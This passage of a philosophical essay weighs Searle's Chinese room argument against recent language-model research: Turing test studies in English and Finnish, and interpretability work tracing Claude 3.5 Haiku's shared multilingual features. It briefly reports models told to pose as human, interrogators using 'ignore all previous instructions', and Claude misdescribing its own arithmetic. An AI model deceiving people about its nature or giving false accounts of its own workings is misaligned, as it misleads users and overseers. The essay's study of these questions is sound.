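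Thagard's more general objection, that philosophers' made-up cases aren't evidence, doesn't depend on pairs of opposing cases. One reason he gives, in *Mind, Consciousness, and Free Will* (2018), is that intuitions vary with ethnicity, gender, age and other factors. The gender difference reported for the Chinese room didn't replicate, but the disagreement within each group fits his general worry. *Introduction* (Fehige and Stuart, 2014) introduces a paper in which Stuart tries to refute Thagard's objection.

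His own evidence against Searle is no more decisive. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks self-driving cars have refuted the Chinese room argument. But Searle could put his operator in the car, as he did with the robot. The cars would refute Searle only if driving well guaranteed understanding, which Searle denies.

Thagard accepts that thought experiments can expose flaws in established theories, so his criticism doesn't rule out Olympia. Maudlin's argument relies on three principles, not on a feeling about buckets of water. Someone who wants to keep a computational theory of consciousness has to say which principle is false, and telling an opposite story wouldn't do that.

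## What the argument shows about today's language models

Searle never had to explain how a program could converse like a person, because he just supposed that his answers would be "absolutely indistinguishable from those of native Chinese speakers" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *Arguing with the Chinese Room*). In 2004, Damper could still object that neither Searle nor anyone else knew how to build a program that would pass the Turing test. Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text and usually get further training in conversation. Several of them have since passed for human in controlled tests.

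### Passing for human

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) presents experiments, first reported in 2025, that ran the game much as Turing described it. An interrogator typed messages to a person and a machine at the same time and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The players were 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, who completed just over 1,000 games. The researchers gave every language model some recent news and told it to convince the interrogator that it was human. They also told some models to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, the conversation program from the 1960s, served as a control.

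Jones and Bergen later repeated the experiment with 205 online recruits and fifteen-minute games. They replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person.

| System | Persona | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 | Yes | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
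| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | – | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | – |

If interrogators couldn't tell the machine from the person, they would judge the machine to be the human about half the time. ELIZA's low score shows that they weren't just guessing. They chose GPT-4.5 with the persona more often than the real person. Without the persona, the students usually identified both models as machines. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions, and that a language model without any would fail by admitting that it was an AI.

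*Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's figure of at most 70 per cent was a forecast of how often interrogators would be right, not the pass mark. GPT-4.5 met the forecast even without the persona, since interrogators identified the person in 64 per cent of its games.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish because it has much less Finnish text to learn from. They set no time limit, and games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own role instructions after reading the description that human players received. In 36 games, 17 judges identified the person, 16 chose the machine and 3 were too unsure to count. The model met the standard they had set in advance, that judges do no better than chance. But with so few games, the figures they report leave a wide margin of error. The true gap between right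 and wrong verdicts could plausibly range from 30 per cent of games in the machine's favour to 36 per cent in the judges' favour. They also mention a 2025 version of the test by other researchers that had a different result.

No result of this kind fully matches Searle's supposition of a program that is indistinguishable from a native speaker. Interrogators in the American study did best when they typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, and the program Searle imagined would cope with that too. This gap doesn't weaken his argument, because he was willing to grant his critics a perfect program.

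Passing is also weaker evidence of understanding than Turing hoped. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61 per cent included small talk. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude, and others picked a witness who didn't know something "that any AI should know". Jones and Bergen suggest that the test now measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human being. Similarly, the Finnish judges who relied on colloquial language were wrong more often than right.

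Segersven and Henttonen think that people who dismiss passing the Turing test as surface mimicry, as Searle and Block did, underestimate how much competence fluent conversation takes. This is a fair warning to anyone who imagines that a machine could converse fluently using only a phrase book, but it doesn't answer Searle, who denied that competence was understanding.

### A rule book that nobody wrote

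In Searle's story, programmers write the rules, and they know what the answers are supposed to say. A language model's developers write a much shorter program, which adjusts the billions of parameters, or weights, until the model predicts text well. For a text made of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the training program tries to reduce the quantity

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of one half, it adds about 0.7 to L. If the model gave it one chance in a hundred, it adds about 4.6. The training program then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

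A language model learns that "large" is the opposite of "small" without anyone writing a rule that says so. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, the AI company Anthropic explains that its model Claude learned its own strategies during training, and that they "arrive inscrutable to us".

On Searle's premises, it does not matter how the weights were produced, because a trained model is a formal procedure like any other. The operator could also carry out the training, since that is a program too, and adjusting the weights would teach him no more Chinese than using them.

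The word "syntax" can cause confusion here. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes a traditional picture in which meaning builds on syntax, and the use of language in context builds on meaning. On that picture, one could say that language models lack even syntax. This makes sense if "syntax" means the grammar of a language, which engineers don't build into the models. But Searle called any procedure syntactic if it works only on the form of symbols, and multiplying weights fits that description.

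The origin of the weights matters more to philosophers such as Dretske, who thought that learning can give a state genuine content. It also affects a common explanation of the room's good answers. Damper's students credited them to the engineer who wrote the manual, but engineers can build a model that answers in Finnish without knowing any Finnish themselves. The millions of people who wrote the training text deserve some of the credit, but people also learn most of what they know from others. The important question is whether the model stores other people's sentences, like Block's machine, or has learned general methods that work on new ones.

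Many current models also take in pictures and sound. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) sums up Searle's answer to this as "just more Chinese". An image reaches a model as numbers, just as text does, so the operator in the room would only have more arithmetic to do. But someone who thinks meaning depends on connections with the world will see a real difference between such a model and the sealed room.

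A model with tools can also write a program, run it and correct it after an error, which gives it the inputs and outputs that Bender and Koller's Java learner lacked. Searle could reply, as he did about the robot, that the operator only gets more symbols.

A functionalist has a better reason to care about tools. The operator would send out polite thanks for a warning that his water is poisoned and then drink the water. If someone warns a model with tools that a file is corrupted, the model can acknowledge the warning and leave the file alone. A functionalist would count this as part of believing that the file is corrupted, while Searle would count it only as more behaviour.

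*Symbol grounding in computational systems* also argues that Searle "grants too much" by putting a person in the room. The operator understands his English instructions and knows that Chinese is a language whose symbols refer to things. A processor lacks this knowledge, so a machine starts in a worse position than the man. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a processor could work out what its symbols mean, but the systems reply doesn't depend on the processor being able to do so.

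### The opposite of "small" in three languages

You can't tell what any of a language model's weights do by reading a printout of them. Interpretability researchers try to work this out, and one of their best-known results involves Chinese.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The model's individual units often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of it. This network has 30 million "features", each active on relatively few texts. The researchers labeled features, for example as "opposites", based on the texts that activate them. They then traced which features influenced which, and tested the resulting diagram by changing features inside the original model.

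Researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found three groups of features each time. One group represented smallness, another represented the request for an opposite, and the third kept track of the language. The first two groups were largely the same in all three languages. Together they activated features for largeness, and the language features turned this into "large", "grand" or the Chinese word.

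The researchers could change each component separately:

- They replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, which they had taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using.
- They replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
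- They replaced the features for one language with those for another. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

In this work, Anthropic asked whether a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" run side by side or share a common core, and found something in between. Of the 27 features in the diagrams' multilingual parts, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams. When the researchers compared translated paragraphs, sharing was greatest in the network's middle layers, while the first and last layers were specific to each language. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between languages with different scripts.

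The shared features for largeness push more directly towards the English word than towards the French or Chinese one, so Lindsey and colleagues call English the default output. This raises the possibility that the model may think in English and translate the result. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested a related possibility by training their own models on different mixtures of languages. They also found shared features, with the choice of language made mostly in later layers, even in models that had seen no English, so a shared core doesn't depend on English.

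The experiments on the original model make the broad outline credible, but the details are less certain. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to report. The readable network only approximates the real one. To replace opposites with synonyms, they had to boost the new features to about six times their natural strength. Their method also can't show how the request for an opposite leads from "small" to "large", a crucial step, because that step depends on attention, which moves information between positions in the text.

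### Understanding, or more syntax?

For people who think understanding is a matter of organisation, these features look like a small part of understanding. Someone who understands "small" can recognise the idea in different words, combine it with other ideas and use the result. The model does each of these things with the same internal states, and changing those states changes its answers in predictable ways. The researchers used a high-level description of the program to predict what would happen inside the machine, then tested those predictions. This makes it harder to object, as Dennett's critics could, that such a description exists only in the mind of the person giving it.

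When the model adds 36 and 59, some features estimate that the answer is near 92, while others determine that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The same 6-and-9 feature is also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps to predict the year of publication, which is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. Levesque's clerk could follow his pamphlet without being able to tell how many apples he had, whereas the model at least applies its addition where nobody has asked it to add.

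Searle could contrast the operator's real understanding of English with his apparent understanding of Chinese because the operator produced the two languages in entirely different ways. We can't draw the same contrast for Claude, since much of the same machinery produces both its English and its Chinese. Searle would conclude that Claude understands neither language.

He would have a reason. The researchers chose the label "smallness", and the model works just as well without it. Antonyms even provide a neat illustration. If opp(x) means the opposite of x, then

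opp(small) = large and opp(large) = small.

If we swap the labels "smallness" and "largeness" on the features, both equations are still true. As with the gate that could compute either "and" or "or", nothing in this part of the network, taken by itself, determines which features are about small things. On this reading, the researchers have found more syntax, in the form of symbols more abstract than words and rules for handling them.

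The obvious reply is that the features are connected to other features. Those for smallness are presumably connected with those for mice and crumbs, and those for largeness with those for elephants. Anyone who swapped the labels for small and large would also have to swap the labels for mice and elephants, and then those for everything the model associates with either. It may be impossible to do this consistently for a whole language, especially if the model also processes photographs.

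Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, uses a thought experiment to argue that an "inherent ambiguity barrier" will always keep models built and trained as they are now from connecting words with definite concepts, however fluent their conversation. Unlike Searle's argument, this one applies only to particular architectures and training methods, so a different kind of model could escape it. Nissani also has to explain how brains avoid the same problem. Searle would cite their causal powers, a claim that the tracing of Claude's features neither supports nor undermines.

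The interpretability results therefore count against defending Searle's verdict by saying that the model only looks up answers, as one could say of Schank's scripts or Block's list. The results don't count against his general claim about programs, because he had already allowed the rule book to contain any program, including one with shared features for smallness.

### The room in recent writing

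Writers on language models often mention the Chinese room alongside arguments about what a system can learn from text. *Pragmatics beyond humans* groups it with the octopus thought experiment and the National Library of Thailand thought experiment, in which a reader who knows no Thai has only Thai books to learn from. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Searle's operator, then Harnad's question of how symbols get connected with things, and then the octopus.

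The octopus and the library reader are trying to learn a language, and each might fail because text alone contains too little information. If so, pictures or conversation could help. Searle's argument is different because his operator runs a finished program and isn't learning anything. Evidence that models learn a great deal from text therefore counts against Bender and Koller's octopus argument, but Searle can accept all of it.

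A footnote in *Agentic Large Language Models* also objects to the story itself, calling it tendentious to use Chinese as an example of unintelligible writing when so many people speak it. But this detail is easy to change. A man in Beijing who knew no English and followed rules for answering English questions would understand no more of them than Searle's operator understands of the Chinese.

On the other side, zinbiel argues in *Searle's Inside Man* that we can learn nothing useful about language models from the room. In the essay, the room has two slots, one for English and one for Chinese, and someone posts the question "Do you know what we've been discussing?" through both. As in Hofstadter's version, the answer is no in English and yes in Chinese, and Searle counts only the no. But the operator produced the English answer with his own brain, without using the rule book. On zinbiel's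 account, Searle uses one cognitive system to judge another that it can barely observe.

Like Perlis's objection, this shows that the "no" is poor evidence about the rule book, but not that the "yes" is any better, since the rules would produce a "yes" whether or not anything understood the question.

The same essay says today's models understand much more than the programs of Searle's day, but it doesn't credit them with deep understanding. It says they lack the knowledge that comes from moving around in the physical world and probably can't watch themselves grasp a meaning. Segersven and Henttonen describe a test that supports the point about physical experience. In a Turing test among rock climbers, a model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear. Unlike Searle, zinbiel expects that future systems could overcome these limits.

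### Does it understand, and is it conscious?

In one ordinary sense, language models understand a good deal. They can follow an unfamiliar instruction, explain a sentence in other words and notice what doesn't fit. This kind of understanding comes in degrees, and a model may understand a contract better than it understands a climber's fear of falling. People can investigate this understanding by asking new questions, watching what the model does with its tools and tracing how it reaches its answers. If understanding also requires felt experience or some power that only brains have, this evidence is not enough to show that a model understands, and the disagreement is about what understanding requires rather than about the model.

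The Chinese room argument doesn't help with the first kind of question, such as whether a model has misunderstood a request, because its conclusion is meant to apply equally to every possible program, including ELIZA and Claude. On the second kind, it depends on assumptions about consciousness and causal powers that its critics reject. Even if the argument were sound, a model might still understand because of its program combined with its training history, its cameras or its actions.

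Whether a language model is conscious is a separate question from whether it understands language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that either can exist without the other. For example, a robot might be about as conscious as a dog and understand no language. A model's own testimony is little help in deciding whether it is conscious. Jones and Bergen found that asking witnesses about human experiences was one of the least effective ways to identify the machine, probably because the training text contains so many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind. A model could describe these experiences whether or not it had any.

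Models can also be wrong about themselves in ways that researchers can check. After Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer. It said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the features the researchers traced had not followed those steps. An operator who ran Claude by hand couldn't settle whether it was conscious either, because he could report only on his own experience.
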